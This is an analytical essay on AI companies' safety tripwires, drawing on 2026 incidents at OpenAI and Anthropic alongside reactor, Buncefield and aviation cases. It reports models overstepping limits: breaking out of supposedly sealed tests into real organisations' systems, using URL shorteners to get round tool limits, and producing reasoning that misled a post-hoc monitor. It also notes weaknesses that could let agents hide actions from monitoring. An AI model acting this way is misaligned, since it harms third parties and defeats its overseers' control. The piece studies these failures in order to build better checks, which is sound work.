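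Johnston conceded that the wording leaves room for doubt. The definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in July may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control over an operating system. One incident is also weak evidence about "many" systems.

This doubt affects only the part of the definition about finding flaws. The part about attack strategies doesn't require flaws of every severity or a large number of targets. The models chose Hugging Face themselves, which suggests they were working from a fairly general goal, and they got past controls that OpenAI had built to contain them. It is less clear whether the strategy was new or whether Hugging Face counts as well defended, since the definition sets no test for either. On the public evidence, the unreleased model seems more likely than not to have met this part of the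 definition. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it didn't, but gave no answer either way at the time.

OpenAI could also have rated the model Critical as a precaution. In February it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out, and in its framework of May 2026 it describes treating models this way "out of an abundance of caution". After the break-in, Critical must have been harder to rule out than High had been for GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI had a much stronger reason to wait for its review this time, because a precautionary Critical rating halts development, whereas a High one brings extra safeguards.

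In September, about six weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. So it had not rated either of the July models Critical, unless the unreleased one was an early version of Astra.

The July incident also weakened OpenAI's earlier defence over GPT-5.3-Codex, that certain safeguards against misaligned models apply only to models with long-range autonomy. The July models reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

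None of the five causes from the older industries fits the argument over the word "Critical". When the Browns Ferry operators found that no water was flowing through the valve, nobody could claim that the loop still worked. OpenAI's critics and defenders can accept the same account of the July events and still disagree about whether the trigger occurred. OpenAI gives a general reason for such difficulties in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. This is a fair description of the science, but OpenAI wrote the definition and could have added a test for "well-defended".

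The events before the break-in are easier to compare with Buncefield. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, cites an admission in OpenAI's technical report that an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but nobody had escalated it. At Buncefield, supervisors repeatedly saw the gauge stick, but the operations manager did not know how often it happened. In both cases, the people who saw the warning sign apparently did not realise what it meant, and those who might have realised did not hear of it.

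In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described changes since the incident. The company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses where a model can use software tools. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Better monitoring makes OpenAI more likely to notice the next warning sign, but the definition of Critical still needs a clearer test.

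### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began the check on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

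Anthropic runs its cyber evaluations without the usual safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. This requirement works like a tripwire condition, because the company must stop testing if the model can reach the internet. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts that suggested internet access.

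Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, so the machines were online even though the prompts described a simulation without internet access. Neither company noticed until July. The three incidents involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In those four, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

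Commentators have disagreed about what the figure of 141,006 means. Anthropic defines it as the number of evaluation runs it reviewed "where Claude could have obtained internet access", and in a later post describes them as transcripts in which it believed such access was possible. thezvi took the figure as the number of times a model had open, unintended access to the internet. Because it is the number of runs Anthropic searched, it does not show how often a model went online, and dividing the six harmful runs by it does not give a meaningful accident rate. Casar complained in September that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered.

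The search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for an independent investigation by METR. These runs had internet access too, and one contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, so it is unlikely that Anthropic has missed another serious case in those records.

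The January break-in went undetected for about seven months. The earliest of the other three went undetected for about three months, close to the median exposure time of 96 days among the reactor faults that Hunter lists for 2024. These periods start with the break-ins, but the misconfiguration came first, so the connection may have been open for longer. Once Anthropic looked, it found three of the incidents within a day. The evidence was already in its files, much as rust and boric acid had been visible on the reactor head at Davis-Besse.

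Anthropic says it might have prevented the incidents or found them sooner by checking every possible path to the internet before a test, monitoring the logs during it, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It describes its review as proactive. Casar objects that Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in its reply to him suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Both are right. No outsider asked Anthropic to search, but the company apparently had no plan to do so before it read about OpenAI.

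The best comparison for the misconfiguration is the Buncefield switch, whose installer misunderstood what the padlock was for. Anthropic believed the test machines were offline and wrote its prompts accordingly. In both cases, a safeguard depended on two organisations understanding it the same way, and neither tested whether it worked.

A small setup mistake is more dangerous with a capable AI model than with passive equipment, because the model looks for other ways to complete its task. The Buncefield switch did nothing when it failed, but when a misconfigured test kept Claude from reaching its simulated target, it searched for alternatives and found real targets.

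The model can also mislead the people and programs that check on it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. Anthropic later withdrew part of this account. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and regrets making strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's writing.

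Anthropic then ran its newest monitoring tools on the old transcripts. The monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying, because the model's written claims led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The leak rate at Davis-Besse and the gauge at Buncefield also gave people false reassurance, but through measurements rather than arguments.

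Anthropic's routine tests before release had not revealed such behaviour. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. The company has added one, and expects other gaps remain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes further changes. The company now monitors most internal work its frontier models do as agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

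### Why candid companies look worse

Anthropic has the longest list of lapses here, and it published nearly all of them itself. When its August report came out, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic may be unusually careless or unusually open, and the number of lapses alone is not enough to tell which.

The number of lapses that the public hears about is roughly the product of three things:

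**published lapses = actual lapses × share found × share published**

Suppose two companies each have ten lapses in a year. The first searches hard, finds eight and publishes them all. The second finds four and publishes one. The first company appears eight times as bad, even though it did a better job of finding and disclosing its lapses. A company that never searches has nothing to disclose, so it appears to have had no lapses.

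If customers and politicians judge companies by this number, managers have a reason not to look. Disclosure can expose a company to criticism. In July, critics used facts that OpenAI had published to accuse it of crossing the Critical threshold. But disclosure also helps other companies find their own faults. Anthropic discovered its break-ins because OpenAI had reported one, and says it published the classifier gap partly so that other developers would look for similar gaps.

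A fairer comparison is how long lapses went undetected and how the company found them, and by that standard Anthropic's record is still poor. Its classifier gap lasted eleven months. An outside tip revealed the stolen access key, a competitor's announcement led to the discovery of three break-ins, and the fourth turned up while staff were preparing files for METR. None of these discoveries came from a scheduled test.

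Anthropic's August report also redacted one incident entirely. Before publishing the report, the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and had it review a draft. Mythos 5 called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for not publishing a less detailed version of the incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair but left the redaction in place. thezvi, who was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading this one, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst.

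The NRC requires reactor operators to report faults, so they have less choice about what share they publish. The number they report therefore depends mainly on how many faults they have and how well they look for them.

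## Checking that a deployment restriction is running

With a simple daily count, Anthropic could probably have found its eleven-month classifier gap within a week. Six checks suit any restriction that must hold all the time, such as a blocking classifier. The first is a list of routes, because a company can only check routes it knows about.

### Finding every route

A company needs a complete list of the ways a request can reach its model. It is unlikely to forget its own app or its API, the interface through which other software uses the model. For Claude, the list would also have to include cloud platforms, the vendors' feedback platforms, outside evaluators, early-access partners, training runs and employees' own coding agents. For each route, the list should state which safeguards must run, which do run, and who is responsible.

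A new safeguard often reaches some platforms before others. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that looks for misuse spread over many requests. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* lists four platforms that offered it and a fifth, Microsoft Foundry, where support was still planned. This broke no rule, because customers choose whether to use the system. If a policy had required it on every platform, the missing Foundry support would have been a gap in coverage.

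Every answer from the model comes from a computer that holds a copy of its weights, so the company can list the routes to the model by searching for copies and tracing which programs can send requests to each one. This is safer than asking each team, which leaves out any routes the teams have forgotten. The search still misses copies outside the company's control, and its results go out of date when an engineer opens a new route. It also doesn't show whether the classifier works on the routes it finds.

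### Comparing requests served with requests screened

Reconciliation means comparing two counts that should match. If the servers answered 10,000,000 requests yesterday and the classifier screened 9,990,000, either 10,000 requests went unscreened or one of the counts is wrong. Nobody has to read a conversation, so the check also works where a customer's contract forbids the company from reading them.

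Roughly 400,000 exchanges a day went unscreened on Anthropic's feedback platforms, so comparing daily counts of raw transcripts and screening records should have shown the shortfall almost immediately. This check works only if the two counts come from separate systems. If both had come from the log that Anthropic's internal-use flag disabled, both would have left out the unscreened exchanges and matched.

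Small differences between the number of requests served and the number screened are normal, because some requests time out and others are sent twice. But if staff ignore any difference below 0.1 percent of ten million requests a day, they will miss a forgotten test account that sends 5,000 unscreened requests a day. Counting each route separately makes the account easy to notice, because all 5,000 requests on its route are unscreened. However, the counts would also match if the classifier received every request and approved all of them.

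### Test inputs, and how many to send

The illustrative condition for Model M requires staff to send forbidden requests down each route. If the classifier is off, the model may answer them and produce the material the company wants to prevent. Staff can instead send a marker, a harmless, meaningless phrase that the classifier always blocks. To test output screening, they can ask the model to build a second marker from its parts, so that the full phrase appears only in the answer. The test passes only if the exchange stops, because a classifier that only records a warning does not meet the limit.

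Blocking the marker phrase shows only that the classifier is connected and able to block. If a special rule recognises the phrase, the classifier could stop recognising weapons content without anyone noticing. The lights at Browns Ferry had a similar weakness because they tracked the valve's mechanism rather than the flow of water. The company therefore still needs to test the classifier with some real forbidden requests, under close supervision.

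Suppose the classifier fails to run on a fraction p of all traffic. A random test input, or probe, misses the gap with probability 1 − p, and n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of finding the gap, this must be at most 0.05, which gives

**n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)**

For a gap of 1 percent the answer is 299 probes, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

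| Share of traffic unscreened | Probes for a 95% chance of finding it | Probes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a restriction fails to cover a small fraction p of requests, it takes about 3/p random probes to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the gap. Even if 299 probes find no failures, there could still be a gap just below 1 percent, which would affect nearly 100,000 requests a day in a system that handles ten million.

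The formula also requires the probes to be a random sample of all traffic. If staff draw them from the company's inventory and the feedback platforms are not on it, they cannot find that gap, however many probes they send.

Random probes are inefficient when a gap affects one whole route. If one of 100 known routes of equal size is broken, sending one probe down each is certain to find the fault, and takes 100 probes instead of 299. Random probes are better for faults spread across routes, such as one server in a hundred running an old version of the software, so it makes sense to use both.

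Testing with real forbidden requests can also cause false alarms. If a working classifier blocks 98 percent of them, 300 requests will produce six failures on average even when the classifier is connected, and staff would soon learn to ignore the result. A working classifier should block the marker every time, so a single failure is reason to investigate.

### Silent logs, old exemptions and changed settings

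Another alarm, like the one on later versions of the Buncefield gauge, should sound when a route keeps answering requests but its log stops growing. The alarm has to run on a separate system, or whatever stops the log may stop the alarm too. An alarm that only detects when a log stops growing would miss traffic that was never logged, as apparently happened on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

Some exemptions from a safeguard are necessary. Anthropic, for example, reduces its safeguards for cyber evaluators and some early-access partners who do defensive work. Each exemption should have an expiry date, after which the safeguard comes back on automatically. Anyone who still needs the exemption will then ask for it. With a 30-day limit, the flag on the feedback platforms would have lapsed unless somebody had renewed it and seen no problem with 50,000 outsiders having a label meant for internal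 use. However, people do renew things out of habit, and an expiry date cannot reveal misuse before that date. It also helps if each exemption switches off only one function, unlike the flag, which disabled both logging and blocking.

The last check is to have a second person approve every change to a safeguard's settings, which can stop a mistake before it takes effect. Anthropic already has an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code. But reviews can break down under pressure, as they did for Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. By spring 2026 it was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments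 it was using.

A second reviewer is also little help when both reviewers share a false belief. Two engineers who think a test machine is offline will both approve its settings. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape from the test environment first, with no internet access and under close human supervision. This comes closer to testing the isolation directly. Later checks are still needed because a safeguard can crash even when nobody has changed anything.

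### The checks applied to Model M

The condition for Model M already includes a daily test and a test after every software change. The additions below cover the other checks. As before, the numbers are placeholders.

| Part | Illustrative addition |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Every week, search for all machines that hold Model M AND all valid access keys. Close any route that is not on the list. |
| Reconciliation | Every hour, compare requests answered with requests screened on each route. A route fails if more than 1 in 1,000 is unaccounted for. |
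| Test inputs | Every hour, send both markers down each route. Every day, send 300 more at random across all traffic. |
| Logging | A route fails if it answers requests for 10 minutes without a new log entry. |
| Exemptions | Each one names a user, a purpose AND a single safeguard. It ends after 30 days. |
| Changes | A second person approves any change to a safeguard's settings, AND sends the markers afterwards. |

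Suppose a cloud partner changes a setting at 10:05 on Monday without telling the company, and the classifier stops receiving requests from that route. The 11:00 reconciliation finds the gap and the owner has 15 minutes to close the route, so the exposure lasts at most 70 minutes. If the company relied on a daily test at 9:00 instead, nobody would notice for almost 23 hours.

If the classifier instead receives every request and approves them all, the counts match and the log looks normal, so only the markers reveal the fault. If an engineer copies Model M to a research machine, the hourly checks will miss the copy because they don't cover that machine. The weekly search can take up to seven days to find it, which makes the inventory the slowest part of the scheme. The company could speed this up by making the weights unusable on unregistered machines.

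### Tying a safety argument to live measurements

These checks show whether one safeguard is running, but a company's case for releasing a model usually depends on many assumptions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a safety case in the usual way, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers typically write a safety case before release, and it can become wrong afterwards.

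A dynamic safety case ties its assumptions to indicators that the company keeps measuring. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that applies this principle. Developers supply provisional evidence while they build the system, and measurements from the running system later replace it.

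UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, similarly requires safety performance indicators, which work as small tripwire conditions. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) explains that each indicator consists of a measured quantity and a threshold, and belongs to one claim in the safety case. For the claim that a car notices pedestrians in time, the indicator might be the number of late detections per thousand kilometres. If the number passes the threshold, the claim no longer holds and the company must find out why and respond. It might lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the whole fleet.

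The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. Lagging indicators alone do not meet it. This is clearly right for a classifier that guards against biological weapons, because a lagging indicator would reveal a failure only after an attack.

An AI company could build a similar set for the claim that nobody can get weapons advice from its model:

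| Assumption | Possible leading indicator |
|---|---|
| The classifier screens every exchange | Share of answered requests with no screening record |
| Attackers rarely get past the classifier | New universal jailbreaks found each month |
| The company has vetted every exempt user | Exempt accounts with no current vetting record |

Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on all three assumptions. The first indicator would have shown the gap on the feedback platforms from the start, provided that the count of requests included them. The company now has a suitable tool for the second. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which was meant to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic compared the system with bounties it had run between April and September.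 Running the system every month against the live classifier would produce a number that staff could track.

An indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim behind it is false, as the leak rate did at Davis-Besse. Ratiu and colleagues accept this, and add that a large safety case has too many claims to measure them all. They propose "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the indicators perform. One goes off when a serious loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. An AI company could count the lapses it discovers through tips or by accident while every indicator looks normal, a measure on which Anthropic's indicators did badly in 2026.

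The proposal is at an early stage and describes its set of meta-indicators as incomplete. UL 4600 also lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe". An AI company with the same freedom could choose indicators it expects to pass.

### Which model is answering?

Outsiders cannot run most of these checks because they have no access to a company's servers, but the company can give them some evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, explains that automated monitors send suspicious cybersecurity requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. Developers can see in the request logs which model responded, so they can tell when the restriction is applied to their own requests. However, they have to trust that the logs name the right model, and they can't see which of other people's requests the monitors missed.

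Statistical tests use a model's answers, rather than its label, to check whether an API runs the model its provider advertises. This matters for safety because a provider may save money by serving a cheaper or compressed version that behaves differently.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several such tests on openly available models. They trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by compressed versions of the same models. The classifiers were right 48.7 to 51.7 percent of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had distinguished unrelated models with about 98 percent accuracy. Asking models to identify themselves also worked badly. They seldom reported correctly what size they were or whether they had been compressed, and an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" was often enough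 to make them give a false name.

A dishonest provider can also prepare for a test by diverting only some requests to the cheap model, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the genuine one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns about such evasion and aims for a test that does not depend on unusual queries. A company could evade the markers in the same way, by blocking the marker phrases and screening nothing else. Markers therefore help an honest company find its own mistakes but give little proof to an outsider who doubts the company.

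### An experiment with 26 honest providers

Honest providers run the same model with different settings, so a test for model substitution can easily produce false positives. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these differences from real substitution.

The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model. For each word or word fragment in a reply, the copy gives a surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that fragment. Adding up over the reply gives a score:

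**z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)**

Here s is the actual surprisal, H is the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σ² is its variance. A typical reply scores near zero. The provider's settings tend to shift all the replies' scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature (how random the output is) that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3. The provider fails if there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would produce.

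The researchers collected 143,955 replies. They tested 26 honest services that each offered either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and simulated 4,000 audits of each service, with 200 requests per audit. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9 percent, so an auditor who checked all 26 once would expect fewer than two false alarms.

For dishonest services, they mixed real replies from cheaper models with replies from the genuine one. When 10 percent of the replies came from a substitute, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99 percent. The results for Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings vary widely:

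| Substitute for 10% of replies | Caught with 200 requests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% |

The last two rows show the same older model served in two ways. One escaped detection, and doubling the number of requests did not help. The test caught it only 7 percent of the time even when it wrote a quarter of the replies, so passing the test can't rule out substitution.

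The experiment has other limits. The researchers built the dishonest services themselves, so none of them was trying to evade the test. The 6.9 percent figure excludes ten further services, which the researchers analysed separately because they compressed the model heavily, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature. An adapted version of the rank-based test caught no 10 percent substitution, but the researchers were comparing it with their own method and may not have been impartial. The most serious limit here is that the auditor needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

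If a substitute model produces 10 percent of replies, 29 requests have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of its replies, and 200 requests will almost certainly include several. Those replies are hard to recognise, whereas a marker is either blocked or not. Even a perfect identity test would not show whether a classifier had screened the exchange, because the right model can run without one.

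### Signed logs and attested hardware

A company could also give outsiders records that it can't secretly rewrite. In a signed log, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, and the company signs the latest entry with a secret key. If the company sends an auditor the latest fingerprint every day, it can't later change or delete an old entry without creating a mismatch that the auditor can detect.

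The signature does not show that the entries were true or that the log was complete. During the eleven-month gap, a signed log of Anthropic's screening could have been intact and still have omitted 133 million exchanges. Signing hourly counts of requests served and requests screened would be more useful, preferably with the count of requests served coming from equipment that the safeguards team does not control.

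Hardware attestation gives evidence about the software itself. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot easily tamper with. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key built into the chip. An outsider can then compare this fingerprint with that of a version an auditor has examined. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising way to prove which model a provider runs, but it needs suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model's weights. These need no trusted chip, but they still require far too much computation for large models.

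Attestation might not have exposed Anthropic's flag. If the approved software includes a legitimate option to skip the classifier, the software's fingerprint is the same whether or not a request uses that option. The auditor would have to read the code and object to the option, or insist that the signed counts include every use of it. Attestation also covers only the machines that take part, so a company still needs the inventory to find any server it left out.

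### Anthropic's controls on internal inference

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The controls cover internal inference, meaning the use of trained models by the company's own staff. The protections include a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had put this classifier into its internal cyber evaluations and a modified version into higher-risk training environments.

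The announcement does not explain how the new controls work. Presumably they will block an agent from starting if it lacks the required protections. This is better than finding a weak configuration later, as long as every internal way of starting an agent goes through the controls. The word "accidentally" suggests that they are not designed to stop an employee who deliberately avoids them.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has finished them, and the August announcement set no target date. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, relaying a TechCrunch report, reported that Anthropic was still planning to move its internal agents to central, isolated infrastructure with more frequent classifier checks. This may or may not be the same project, but it would help either way, because requests are easier to count when they all pass through one place.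 Anthropic had meanwhile cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents until it was confident it could control and track them.

One reason for that step was model behaviour that checks on a safeguard might miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. A test of the tool could have found the limits working as designed even while Claude was getting around them. The inventory for a capable agent therefore has to include ways out of the system as well as ways in, and the model may find a way out before the staff do.

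Anthropic published a target date of 1 January 2027 for the jailbreak-finding system, and later published the date it finished. If it did the same for the inference controls, outsiders could at least tell whether those controls were late.

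## Acting on a trigger before the deadline

When a check finds a fault, someone has to decide what to do, and there are usually more options than carrying on or stopping. Airlines face this decision constantly, because an airliner has so many parts that something is often broken.

### How an aircraft flies with a known fault

Regulators certify an aircraft on the assumption that everything installed on it works. Applied strictly, this would ground an aircraft with a dead landing light even if it flew only by day. Airlines avoid this with a minimum equipment list that sets out which items may be out of order, for how long and under what restrictions.

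The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how US airlines draw up and use these lists. A board of specialists writes a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline adapts it to its own fleet, and an FAA inspector must approve the result. The airline may make its list stricter than the master list, but never more lenient. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work. If such an item is broken, the aircraft is grounded, much as the default rule for reactors shuts down the plant.

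Each item belongs to one of four repair categories:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | The time stated in the item's own entry |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

These are calendar days, and the day of discovery does not count. If a mechanic records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until midnight at the end of 29 January, which is 86 hours. As with reactors, the time runs from discovery, no matter how long the part was already broken.

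Even before the deadline, an entry may impose conditions, called provisos, that apply from the next takeoff. A proviso may ban extended operations, which are flights on routes where the nearest suitable airport is unusually far away. It may also keep the aircraft below 24,000 feet, or require a mechanic to lock a valve shut first. The FAA does not accept an airline's list with only the words "as required by" the regulations. The list must state what the regulations require, so the crew doesn't have to work it out before departure.

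The airline itself tracks the deadline. It should record when staff defer a repair and when they complete it, and state by job title who manages the programme. A supervisor should review how many deferred faults each aircraft has, why each repair is late and when it will be done. The number matters because two faults that are tolerable separately may be dangerous together, as they were at Buncefield. Each deferred fault should also appear on the dispatch release, the document that sets the conditions for a flight.

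The list applies until the pilot adds power for takeoff. If a fault appears while the aircraft is taxiing, it can't take off until the airline has repaired the fault or formally deferred the repair. In the air, the crew uses the flight manual and emergency checklists instead, because the aircraft can't stop. An AI company running a test is nearly always like an aircraft on the ground, because it can stop at any moment. A released product that hospitals depend on is closer to an aircraft in flight.

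### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an unused emergency exit opening. The rush of air pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy, but the two seats nearest the hole were empty. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

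The airline had already restricted this aircraft. According to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, a warning light for the automatic control of cabin pressure had come on during flights on 10 November, 7 December, 3 January and 4 January. Alaska required its technical staff to evaluate any defect reported twice in ten days, and on 4 January the airline requested more troubleshooting. It also kept the aircraft off certain extended-range routes, so that the aircraft would be near a maintenance base if the light came on again. The policy on repeated defects was a good one, and a similar rule at Buncefield, where the fuel gauge stuck about once a week, would have brought in someone to look for the cause.

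NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found no evidence that the warning lights were connected to the accident, although the last one came on a day before the sudden loss of cabin pressure. The pressure controllers had stored the same fault signature all four times, and their manufacturer considered it consistent with an intermittent microchip failure. Ten of the 585 controllers the manufacturer had repaired over three years showed the same signature, and all ten had chips from the same lot as this aircraft's. On the two January flights, for which detailed data survived, the backup controller took over and cabin pressure stayed normal.

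The plug came off because four bolts were missing. One bolt in either of the two lower positions would have held it. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory to reach faulty rivets, without creating the record Boeing required whenever staff removed a part. The record would have listed the steps and signatures needed to restore the plug. Someone closed it without the bolts, and nobody inspected the work. Over the aircraft's first 154 flights, the plug moved up by fractions of an inch until it cleared the fittings that held it in. A routine preflight inspection could not have revealed this.

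The airline therefore followed its restriction fully, but the restriction did not address the missing bolts. The restriction may still have made the accident less severe. Value the Markets' *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* quotes NTSB member J. Todd Inman as saying that the accident would have been worse over the ocean. That is true of a failure far from land, but this plug failed during the climb, when a flight to Hawaii would still have been fairly close to the coast.

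Accounts differ on why the aircraft was under restriction. Inman mentioned an unresolved fuel pump fault and said the airline had gone beyond FAA requirements. Airways attributes the restriction to the airline's policy on repeated maintenance reports. The NTSB report supports both explanations, because it describes one restriction for the warning light and another for a fuel pump whose repair the airline had deferred under its minimum equipment list.

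### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic took at least eight comparable actions between July and November 2026.

| Trigger | Action | Time taken | Decided by | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July: OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | Pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run | Announced 29 days later | OpenAI | Largest run restarts on 28 August; no public test |
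| 23–24 July: Anthropic finds signs of internet access in sealed tests | Stops cyber evaluations | Same day | Anthropic | Better isolation and live monitoring |
| The same incidents | Pauses higher-risk training for several weeks | Within weeks | Anthropic | A new classifier, plus manual review in some cases |
| 7 August: OpenAI can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Pauses some work on Astra, then limits its cyber functions | Limits in place at release on 3 September | OpenAI | Work must meet stronger controls |
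| 20 September: an OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | Pauses training and tool use of its most capable models | Apparently the same day | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| September: GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope in tests | Shelves the release planned for October | Before release | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | A better balance of capability and unauthorised behaviour |
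| Autumn: Anthropic finds its misuse classifiers too weak | Pauses general release of new frontier models | Shortly before 30 November | Anthropic | Better classifiers |
| November: no incident; Anthropic raises its safety standard | Delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Before training began | Anthropic; its chief executive announced it | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress by January |

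OpenAI responded slowly in the summer and quickly in September. Axios reported the first pause on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It must have begun around 20 September, the date the Press Trust of India gave for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which is probably a typing error, because otherwise OpenAI would have kept training for more than two weeks after the incident.

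During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and barred internet access during frontier training before resuming it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

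Anthropic resumed work in stages, which is safer than restarting everything on the same day. It restarted its internal cyber evaluations after installing a classifier that blocks escape attempts, scanning recent transcripts and moving its high-risk tests to stronger isolation. The outside evaluations restarted after Anthropic asked its partners to commit to new safety practices. By the end of August most of the paused training was running again, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier.

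On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, and a separate pause in general releases with no stated length. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the six-week delay moved pretraining from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

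Almost all these accounts attribute the decision to the company as a whole, whereas an airline has to say which job is responsible. At an AI company, outsiders usually can't tell whether the person who approved a restart was also responsible for the launch date.

### Which actions a published rule required

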